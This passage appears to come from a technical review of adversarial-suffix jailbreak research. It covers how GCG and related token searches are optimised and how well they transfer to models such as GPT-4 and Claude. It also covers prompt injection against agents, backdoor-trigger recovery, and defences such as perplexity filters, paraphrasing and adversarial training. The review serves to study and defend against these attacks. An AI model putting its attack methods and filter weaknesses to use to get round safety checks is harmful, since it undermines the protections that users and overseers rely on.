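| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of the four | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

These figures are now history. Zou and colleagues told the developers about the attack before publishing and expected their examples to stop working.

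The bottom row contains the best-known results. It counts a behaviour as a success if at least one of the four strings worked, which is a fair measure of what an attacker with four tries could do. No single string was that reliable, and the best one worked 34.5% of the time on GPT-4. If the strings had succeeded independently, the three with known rates would have covered about 65% of the behaviours. All four covered only 46.9%, so they must have tended to work on the same requests, and more strings of the same kind would probably have added little.

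Zou and colleagues gave PaLM 2, a Google model, even more chances to fail. Its replies varied at random, so they generated eight for each string and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. With four strings, that makes up to 32 attempts per behaviour.

The 388 behaviours were new, so the results show that the suffixes work on requests other than those used to find them. Each behaviour accounts for about a quarter of a percentage point, so the 2.1% for Claude 2 amounts to eight behaviours. But the test set is less varied than its size suggests, since 25 of AdvBench's instructions mention a bomb. The number of suffixes is a bigger source of uncertainty than the number of behaviours, because it is hard to tell from only three searches what a fourth would have found.

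The paper's prose gives other success rates for GPT-4, 53.6% in one passage and "over 50%" in another. The introduction gives rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together. Zou and colleagues don't explain the differences. The 46.9% figure is the safest to use because it comes with a breakdown by string.

### The choice of source model

With Guanaco added to the search, attack success rose from 2.6% to 37.6% on Claude 1 but fell from 34.5% to 29.1% on GPT-4. The search on the larger group of models produced only one suffix, so luck could explain some of these changes.

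A more general explanation is that Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which makes it a partial copy of GPT-3.5, and attacks on image classifiers transfer especially well between a model and its copies. Zou and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from the table that newer models, or Claude in particular, are more robust. They suggest repeating the test with models trained on the outputs of Claude and GPT-4. One of their charts partly covers this. Suffixes found on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs had the highest average success on a group of black-box models, but the average doesn't show whether Claude itself became easier to attack. Claude's chat interface also seemed to have a separate content filter that blocked some requests before the model saw them.

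A suffix can also fit its source models too closely, so a lower loss on those models does not guarantee better transfer. In the run with Vicuna and Guanaco, the loss fell throughout the 500 steps, but success on the black-box models rose during the first half and then declined.

### Retests on other open models

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) is the strongest challenge to the claim of universal transfer. Meade, Patel and Reddy repeated the searches on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco, made three suffixes for each combination, and tried them on 13 open models. They reported how much each suffix increased the share of harmful replies, rather than the raw success rate. For example, an increase from 8% without the suffix to 30% with it counts as 22 percentage points. The classifier Llama Guard judged the replies.

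Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B even when the search hadn't used those models. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase was zero. All three had learned from judgements of which replies are better (preference training), while the more vulnerable models had mostly learned only by imitating good replies (supervised fine-tuning).

A model can learn to refuse harmful requests without becoming robust to attack. Meade and colleagues trained a base version of Llama 2 on conversations with replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The resulting copy seemed almost as safe as the original when tested with plain requests from five sets of harmful requests, giving harmful replies to an average of 0.2%, compared with none for the original. But GCG sharply raised the copy's rate within the first few steps, while it took much longer to work on the original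 and often failed.

This doesn't prove that preference training protected the original. The developers who used it may also have put more work into safety in other ways. OpenChat-3.5-7B resisted transferred suffixes without preference training for safety, so preference training can't be the whole explanation.

White-box access helped less than the 2023 results suggested. When Meade and colleagues searched directly on Llama-2-13B-Chat, three suffixes raised the share of harmful replies by an average of only 4 percentage points. Two of the three produced no harmful replies after 24 hours of searching. Suffixes also did not transfer reliably between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

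They also repeated the universal attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat using the older check for refusal phrases:

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Behaviours used in the search | New behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, one suffix | 88% | 84% |
| Meade and colleagues, best of three | 84.6% | 59.7% |
| Meade and colleagues, average of three | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The best run nearly matched the original result on the behaviours used in the search, so white-box attacks on a preference-trained model were possible. But results varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 30 points in the first column.

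Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They drew no firm conclusion from either result because OpenAI could have changed the models or added filters without saying so. They claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes for the resistant models, not that none exist. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), has a milder title and describes the triggers as "not consistently transferable", which fits the evidence better.

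Suffixes transferred much more reliably between requests than between models. Those found on the fine-tuned models with 25 AdvBench instructions also worked on the other 25 in the test set, and on separate collections covering subjects such as hate speech.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found the same contrast in AI agents, which use tools such as email and calendars on a person's behalf. The study adapted GCG to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action, such as sending a message. Injections optimised on several tasks also worked on new tasks and in new settings, but those optimised on small open models did not transfer to OpenAI's GPT-5.

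In this study, GCG succeeded only 24.1% of the time on its source model, Qwen3-4B, compared with 45.2% for TAP, a black-box method in which one language model writes and revises attacks on another. TAP also succeeded about 5% of the time when run against GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues attribute GCG's weaker results to unstable optimisation with a reasonable amount of computation. The failure to transfer is therefore a real obstacle for this kind of attacker, but a better search or a source model closer to the target might do more. The figures are also for prompt injection, so they don't carry over directly to getting a chatbot to answer a harmful request.

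### What makes a suffix transfer

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) investigated why some suffixes transfer. For each of four open models, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried the suffixes on the other requests.

Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A suffix could fail on the request used to find it but succeed on others. This variation may explain why the results of the four strings in the 2023 tests overlapped so much on GPT-4. Suffixes found on Llama 3.2, which was harder to attack, transferred better to Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did to Llama.

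Ball and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' internal vectors. At a chosen layer, they averaged the vectors for harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{refusal}} = \text{mean}(\mathbf{a}_{\text{harmful}}) - \text{mean}(\mathbf{a}_{\text{harmless}})$$

This is called the refusal direction. Earlier work had found that subtracting it from a model's internal vectors makes refusals rarer, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. The "push" of a suffix is how far it moves a request back along that direction:

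$$\text{push} = \mathbf{a}_{\text{request}} \cdot \mathbf{v}_{\text{refusal}} - \mathbf{a}_{\text{request+suffix}} \cdot \mathbf{v}_{\text{refusal}}$$

If a request scores 8 on its own and 3 with the suffix, the push is 5.

A stronger push was associated with more transfer between requests on all four models. When Ball and colleagues considered push alone, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and about 35 on Llama 2. Similarity of meaning between the old and new requests mattered much less, explaining less than 5% of the variation on any model. Movement at right angles to the refusal direction was linked to success when considered alone, but once the analysis included push, its effect was smaller and changed sign between models.

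As with the position of the GPT-2 trigger, the push could result from the suffix's effect rather than cause it. To test this, Ball and colleagues made the search on Llama 3.2 also reward a stronger push. At the best of six settings, success rose from 1.38% to 2.14% of 40,000 request-suffix combinations. This supports a causal role, but the gain is small in absolute terms and comes from the best setting. The analysis is also weaker for transfer between models. When suffixes found on Qwen were tried on Llama 3.2, there were too few successes to identify any significant factor.

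### Perplexity filters

A defence can block a suspicious message, or alter it before the model reads it, without making the model itself robust. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested several such defences against GCG suffixes optimised on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B.

A perplexity filter targets GCG's suffixes, which look like gibberish. It scores each message by the average negative log-probability of its tokens, which is ARCA's fluency score with the sign reversed, and blocks any message that scores above a threshold. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score of any plain AdvBench request, so the filter lets all of these harmful requests through and leaves the model to refuse them.

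A second version scores the message in pieces of 10 tokens and blocks it if any piece is too improbable. Suppose higher scores mean less probable text, and a 30-token request averages 3 per token while a 20-token suffix averages 9. The whole message averages 5.4, but the two pieces containing the suffix still average 9.

Across five open models, the filter that scores pieces of a message caught every attack, and the simpler one missed only 1% of those on ChatGLM-6B. Both filters also blocked some of the everyday instructions in the AlpacaEval collection. The simpler one blocked 6.3% on average, and the one that scores pieces blocked 8.9% on average and 16% when it used Guanaco's probabilities.

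Because attacks are rare, even a filter that catches all of them would mostly flag harmless messages. If one message in a thousand carries a suffix and the filter also blocks 8.9% of the rest, only about 1 in 90 blocked messages is an attack. Jain and colleagues consider that rate of false alarms unacceptable for outright blocking. They think the filter would be more useful as a first step that passes suspicious messages to another defence or helps moderators identify malicious users.

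### Paraphrasing and random alteration

The effect of a suffix depends on its exact tokens, so rewording the message may destroy the attack while keeping the request. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each message before the target model read it:

| Model | Suffix, no defence | Suffix, paraphrased | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
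| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing lowered the attack success rate on Vicuna and Guanaco to about the rate for plain requests. It can't lower the rate much further, because it removes the suffix but leaves the harmful request. Alpaca complied with nearly all plain requests, so removing the suffix made little difference. The small drop on Alpaca came from GPT-3.5 recognising some requests as harmful and refusing to paraphrase them.

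Paraphrasing lowered the quality of ordinary replies on AlpacaEval by roughly 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Sometimes GPT-3.5 answered the user's question instead of rewording it, and the target model then thanked the user for the information. Running a second model on every message also adds cost and delay. Jain and colleagues therefore recommend paraphrasing only the messages that a detector flags.

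Retokenization is a milder change that keeps the text the same but splits it into different tokens. A tokenizer normally builds long tokens by merging shorter ones. If it skips some merges at random, "studying" may reach the model as "study" and "ing". Language models can usually still read such text, perhaps because their training data contains many misspellings and odd splits.

Skipping 40% of the merges lowered the attack's success from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but on Falcon-7B success rose from 70% to 78%. Vicuna's rate of harmful replies to plain requests also rose, from 6% to 11%, probably because its safety training had used normally tokenized text. On AlpacaEval, the share of replies that beat a reference model's fell from 54.4% to 47.6% for Vicuna and from 53.2% to 48.9% for Guanaco. Retokenization therefore protected these models much less than paraphrasing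 did, and still made ordinary replies noticeably worse. SmoothLLM, another 2023 defence, alters characters instead of tokens, because many attack strings stop working after small changes.

All the success rates above are for suffixes optimised without taking the defence into account. Defences tested only against fixed attacks have often proved weaker against attacks adapted to them.

### Adversarial training and the cost of the search

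Adversarial training, which Ebrahimi and colleagues tried with HotFlip's character flips, aims to fix the model instead of its input. It regularly needs new attacks, because a string that fooled the model may stop working after the model's weights change.

That makes the amount of computation each attack needs decisive. For an image classifier, one to five gradient computations can produce a useful training example. The GCG attack that Jain and colleagues used took 513,000 model evaluations, and they estimated that such attacks need five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. Finding one string can take hours on several graphics cards. Even at one hour per string, finding attacks for 10,000 training examples would take the same equipment about 14 months, and many of the early strings would be out of date by the end.

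Jain and colleagues tried a substitute that required less computation. They paired handwritten attacks from an existing collection with a standard refusal and mixed them into the instruction training of LLaMA-7B, where they made up 20% of the examples. The model still complied with 94% of plain harmful requests, compared with 95% after ordinary training, and GCG's success rate stayed at 96%. Training the existing Alpaca-7B model on the mixture for another 500 steps lowered compliance with plain requests to 89%, but GCG still succeeded 95% of the time.

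They also tried training the model to make the harmful replies in the collection less probable. The model then answered most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm", and with fewer harmful examples it repeated a single token. He and Glass had seen a milder form of this problem when their training against insults made common words less probable.

These failures show that learning to refuse handwritten attacks doesn't necessarily protect a model from optimised ones. We can't conclude much from them about adversarial training with real GCG strings, which Jain and colleagues lacked the resources to test. Meade and colleagues got more encouraging results with preference-trained models, which resisted many GCG searches even though some of the models were released before GCG was widely known.

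The computation that the search requires also limits attackers. Jain and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a defence partly by how much computation it forces an attacker to use, and that a defence with known weaknesses can still be worth using if exploiting them takes enough computation. They left open whether someone would develop a much more efficient text search, and the algorithms from *Claudini*'s agents are a step in that direction. Faster searches help attackers, but they also reduce the computation needed to produce examples for adversarial training.

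## The searches compared step by step

How much faster these searches could become depends on where their computation goes. Most of them run the same loop:

1. Set a loss that measures how far the model is from the wanted behaviour.
2. Run the model forward and backward on the current string, and use the gradient to rank the possible token swaps.
3. Run the model on some of the top-ranked swaps to get their true losses.
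4. Keep the best resulting string and repeat from step 2.

The methods differ in what they search for and in how they carry out steps 2 to 4.

| Method | Goal | What it searches | Where it takes the gradient | Positions per step | Exact checks per step | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip (2017) | A wrong label | Edits to a real text | Current text | All | None | Edits with the best estimates |
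| Gibbs-enum (2018) | A chosen reply | The user's whole message | Current message | One | 100 | Best candidate, if it beats the best loss so far |
| Universal triggers (2019) | A chosen behaviour on any input | A short trigger | Current trigger, averaged over a batch | All ranked together, then updated in turn | 100 per position for GPT-2 | Strings with the lowest loss on the batch |
| AutoPrompt (2020) | Right answers | A trigger added to every input | Current trigger, averaged over a batch | One | 10 or 100 | Best candidate on a second batch |
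| GBDA (2021) | A wrong label | Probabilities for every token | Random samples close to real tokens | All | None until the end | Every gradient step |
| PEZ (2023) | A match to a picture, or right answers | A continuous prompt | Nearest real tokens | All | None | Every gradient step |
| ARCA (2023) | A prompt and output with a given property | Both strings | 32 random tokens, averaged | One | 32 | Best candidate, even if the old token was better |
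| GCG (2023) | A reply that agrees to the request | A suffix | Current suffix | All | 512 | Best new string, even if the old one was better |

HotFlip skips step 3 because it chooses edits by their estimates alone. GBDA and PEZ don't follow the loop at all, because they adjust continuous numbers instead of choosing swaps.

The June 2023 study of chat models has no row because it tested existing searches and didn't introduce a new one.

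Most methods stay with real tokens because suffixes made of freely adjustable embeddings can stop working when they are converted to tokens. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, searched for suffixes that make Gemma-2-2B answer English prompts in German. At one setting, adjustable embeddings worked on 96.7% of 30 prompts and real tokens on 53.3%. But when Akar rounded the embeddings to the nearest tokens, none of the answers were in German. The search by He and Glass had run into the same problem eight years earlier.

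### An uneven history

The methods did not each add one improvement to the method before, though the order of the table might suggest that.

Gibbs-enum checked candidates by their true loss in 2018, two years before AutoPrompt. HotFlip, which is older still, compared flips across the whole text. The 2019 trigger search also ranked candidates at every position from one backward pass, but it updated the positions one after another. AutoPrompt considered only one position at each step, and GCG went back to considering many. GCG therefore combines HotFlip's search across positions with gibbs-enum's exact checks, so it can compare swaps at different positions by their true losses.

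GCG also left out some earlier ideas. For simplicity, Zou and colleagues didn't adopt ARCA's averaged gradients. GCG's universal search also ranks and tests candidates on the same requests, whereas AutoPrompt tested them on a fresh batch of examples.

The rule for accepting a swap became looser over time, as the last column of the table shows.

### The work in one step

With a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 640,000 possible swaps at each step. GCG shortlists 5,120 of them (0.8%) and runs exact checks on 512 (0.08%). Over 500 steps, it makes 256,000 exact checks, while testing every swap would take 320 million.

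The three methods divide their computation between gradients and exact checks very differently. To choose one new token, gibbs-enum computes one gradient and checks 100 candidates, ARCA computes 32 gradients and checks 32 candidates, and GCG computes one gradient and checks 512. An exact check takes one forward pass. A gradient also needs a backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so one gradient takes about as much as three checks. By that estimate, gradients account for about three quarters of the computation in ARCA but less than 1% in GCG.

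The obvious way to speed up GCG is therefore to make fewer exact checks or use less compute for each one. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) cites a method that uses a smaller model to discard unpromising candidates before the main model checks the rest. The method ran 5.6 times as fast as ordinary GCG.

### How much the gradient helps

The gradient takes little of the computation, and how much it contributes depends on how rare good swaps are. If only 50 of the 640,000 swaps would lower the loss, a search that tests 512 swaps drawn at random from the whole vocabulary has about a 4% chance of including one of them. If the gradient puts 10 of those 50 into GCG's shortlist, the chance rises to 63%.

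If instead 1% of all swaps would lower the loss, 512 random draws would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time, and the gradient would be useful only for finding swaps that lower the loss more.

This may explain some earlier results. Random triggers did nearly as well as optimised ones at making a classifier mislabel positive film reviews, and random edits did nearly as well as HotFlip's at ruining a translation. The gradient helped much more when the aim was to remove a specific word from the translation.

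In *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) compared GCG with a version of random search. The task was to find a prompt that would recreate a given picture, much as in the original PEZ experiments. Both searches tested 512 single-token swaps per step and kept the best, but random search chose its swaps without a gradient. The pictures came from 100 real prompts, and each search ran for 3,000 steps.

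GCG found prompts that matched the picture better according to CLIP, the score both methods were optimising. But the two were about equal on how closely the new pictures resembled the originals and how close the recovered prompts were in meaning to the real ones. Both searches found nearly their best prompts within about 25 steps.

Williams and colleagues ask why the gradient makes so little difference. This may be partly because CLIP's score is a poor measure of how closely the pictures match the originals. All of the token searches found prompts that scored higher than the original prompts, which suggests that they were exploiting the score. Captions from an ordinary captioning model scored lower than the searches' prompts but produced pictures closer to the originals than GCG's prompts did. The tie between GCG and random search on the pictures is therefore weak evidence of which is better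 at lowering a loss.

PEZ, which relies entirely on gradients, beat both of them on pictures and wording. The results were reversed on chat models, where PEZ nearly always failed and GCG often succeeded.

### Testing the ranking itself

The *ADAPT* study tested GCG's ranking on features of Gemma 2 2B. Each feature is a direction in the model's internal vectors that responds to particular content, such as a topic or a word. The researchers replayed earlier searches for 50 features and tried new swaps along the way.

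Within the top 1,024 tokens, a token's rank was only weakly related to whether it would improve the result, apart from the few very good tokens near the top. When the researchers drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, better-ranked tokens improved the result more often.

The gradient therefore seems more useful for making a shortlist than for ranking the tokens on it. This suits GCG, which ignores the ranking and draws from its shortlist at random.

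BEAST guides its search with the model's token probabilities instead of gradients. It builds a prompt by adding likely tokens and keeping the strings that score best. GCG found a stronger input than BEAST for 56.4% of 486 features, a modest lead. GCG did better in the model's early layers, and BEAST did better in the last ones.

### A competition with hidden triggers

The organisers of a 2023 competition trained a language model to output 100 target strings, each in response to any of ten triggers. Entrants received all the targets, along with the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80.

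Maloyan and colleagues compared several methods on the 1.4-billion-parameter version of the model. The table gives each method two scores from 0 to 1, one for how closely the model's output matched the target and one for how closely the strings the method found matched the hidden triggers.

| Search | Match to the target | Match to the hidden triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Universal triggers | 0.030 | 0.131 |
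| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| GCG, public code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA, public code | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |

Maloyan and colleagues report that most entrants came close to a perfect score for producing the targets, and that even simple evolutionary searches without gradients could do this, though they give no scores for those searches. The task was probably easier than attacking a chat model, because the organisers had trained the model to produce these exact strings.

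The gap between the two GCG scores shows how much the details of a search matter. One team found that a known trigger for one target was a good starting point for finding one for another, even when the targets had no obvious connection. ARCA's public code scored about five times as high as GCG's in this test, but GCG had a clear lead over ARCA on average in *Claudini*. A single comparison is therefore weak evidence that one algorithm is better in general.

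No method came close to recovering the hidden triggers. The best score, 0.167, is about what an entrant would get by submitting random sentences similar to the known triggers. The searches found other strings that produced the same targets. This limits the use of these searches for detecting tampering, since a string that produces a target isn't necessarily one that somebody planted.

### Predicting the gradient

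*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaces GCG's backward pass with a fitted linear formula that estimates the gradient from vectors the model computes partway through its forward pass. GCG then uses this estimate to choose candidates and checks them as usual.

These are the success rates in percent on HarmBench requests:

| Model | Exact gradient | Predicted gradient |
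|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4 | 50.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 17.2 | 19.4 |

The differences are all within the margin of error. The exact checks probably make up for many of the prediction's mistakes, because a poor candidate does no harm if the search rejects it. When Ciosek and colleagues used predicted gradients to adjust embeddings directly, without these checks, the results were much worse. On Qwen2.5-3B, ten steps with exact gradients succeeded 72.1% of the time, compared with 18.7% for ten steps with predicted gradients.

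This doesn't show that GCG would work as well without any gradient, because the study's random baseline involved no search. It was a single suffix of random tokens, which succeeded 8.1% of the time on Llama-2-7B. A fairer test would apply the same exact checks to randomly chosen swaps, as Williams and colleagues did for pictures.

Prediction made the attack about 1.5 to 3 times as fast. That gain is surprisingly large if the gradient takes less than 1% of the computation in a standard GCG step. But even with exact gradients, each attack took only about 5 to 10 seconds, so these searches were probably much smaller than those of 2023 and made fewer exact checks for each gradient. A full-size search would gain much less. The formula also has to be refitted for each model, objective and type of prompt.

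### Finding what activates a feature

The same loop works with many other losses, so researchers also use it to study models and to make them safer.

Researchers usually find out what a feature responds to by running the model on a large collection of text and reading the passages that activate the feature most strongly. *ADAPT* instead searches directly for text that maximizes the activation. This can reveal inputs that the collection doesn't contain. It can also separate things that usually occur together, such as a topic and the language people use to write about it.

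ADAPT begins with a beam search and keeps several separate groups of strings, so that variants of one early success don't crowd out the rest. It then mixes gradient-guided swaps with swaps drawn from the model's predictions. ADAPT found a stronger input than GCG for 70.4% of the 486 features. Three people also rated its texts as easier to interpret than GCG's, although one of them was an author of the paper.

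The method can search for two features at once. Given one feature that responds to Marvel films and another that responds to magnets, it produced a text containing "Stark magnet", where "Stark" refers to the film character Tony Stark.

### Converting between suffixes and steering vectors

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal vectors to push its behaviour in some direction. Using one requires access to the model's internals while it generates text. Akar used GCG to search for a suffix that has the same effect but that anyone could type into a prompt.

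The search minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{p} \lVert a_{\ell,p}(x \,\|\, s) - t_{\ell,p} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $a_{\ell,p}$ is the model's internal vector at layer $\ell$ and position $p$ when the suffix $s$ follows the prompt $x$, and $t_{\ell,p}$ is the vector that steering would have produced there. The sum covers four layers and the template tokens between the user's message and the reply.

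The steering vector made Gemma-2-2B answer in German on 90% of the 30 prompts, and the suffixes did so on 86.7%. Ordinary GCG, with a fixed German sentence as its target string, succeeded on only 36.7%. The suffixes were less successful at imitating a vector that suppresses refusals.

Akar also did the reverse, building steering vectors from suffixes. For each prompt, the program measured how the finished suffix changed the model's internal vectors. It then averaged these changes over all 30 prompts and added the average to the model instead of using a suffix. At double strength, this produced German answers on 80% of the prompts. The test used the same 30 prompts used to build the vector, so it doesn't show how well the vector would work on new ones.

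### Strengthening safety instructions

Many chat applications put a safety instruction before the user's message. A stricter instruction usually makes the model refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) used GCG to find a suffix for the instruction that would improve the model's behaviour on both kinds of request.

They first needed a number for how strongly the instruction affects the model. Let $A_{\text{clean}}$ be the internal vector at the last token of a request without the instruction, and $A_{\text{safe}}$ the vector at the same token with it. The measure is

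$$\lambda = \frac{\langle A_{\text{safe}}, A_{\text{clean}} \rangle}{\lVert A_{\text{clean}} \rVert^2}$$

If the instruction changes nothing, the two vectors are equal and $\lambda$ is 1. The search tries to raise $\lambda$ on harmful requests and keep it near 1 on harmless ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\left[\lambda^2\right] + \rho \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\left[(1 - \lambda^2)^2\right]$$

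A larger $\rho$ puts more weight on leaving harmless requests alone.

With a one-sentence safety instruction, Gemma 3 1B complied with 13.81% of harmful requests and refused 19.59% of harmless ones. Without it, the figures were 26.53% and 11.59%. Compared with the instruction alone, the best suffix found with GCG lowered compliance with harmful requests by 2.81 percentage points and refusals of harmless requests by 3.59 points. Both changes were statistically significant.

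The gains are small. They are probably also slightly overstated, because Dherin and colleagues tested 11 candidate suffixes and selected this one as the strongest. The test also used plain harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether the strengthened instruction would withstand a suffix optimised to defeat it.
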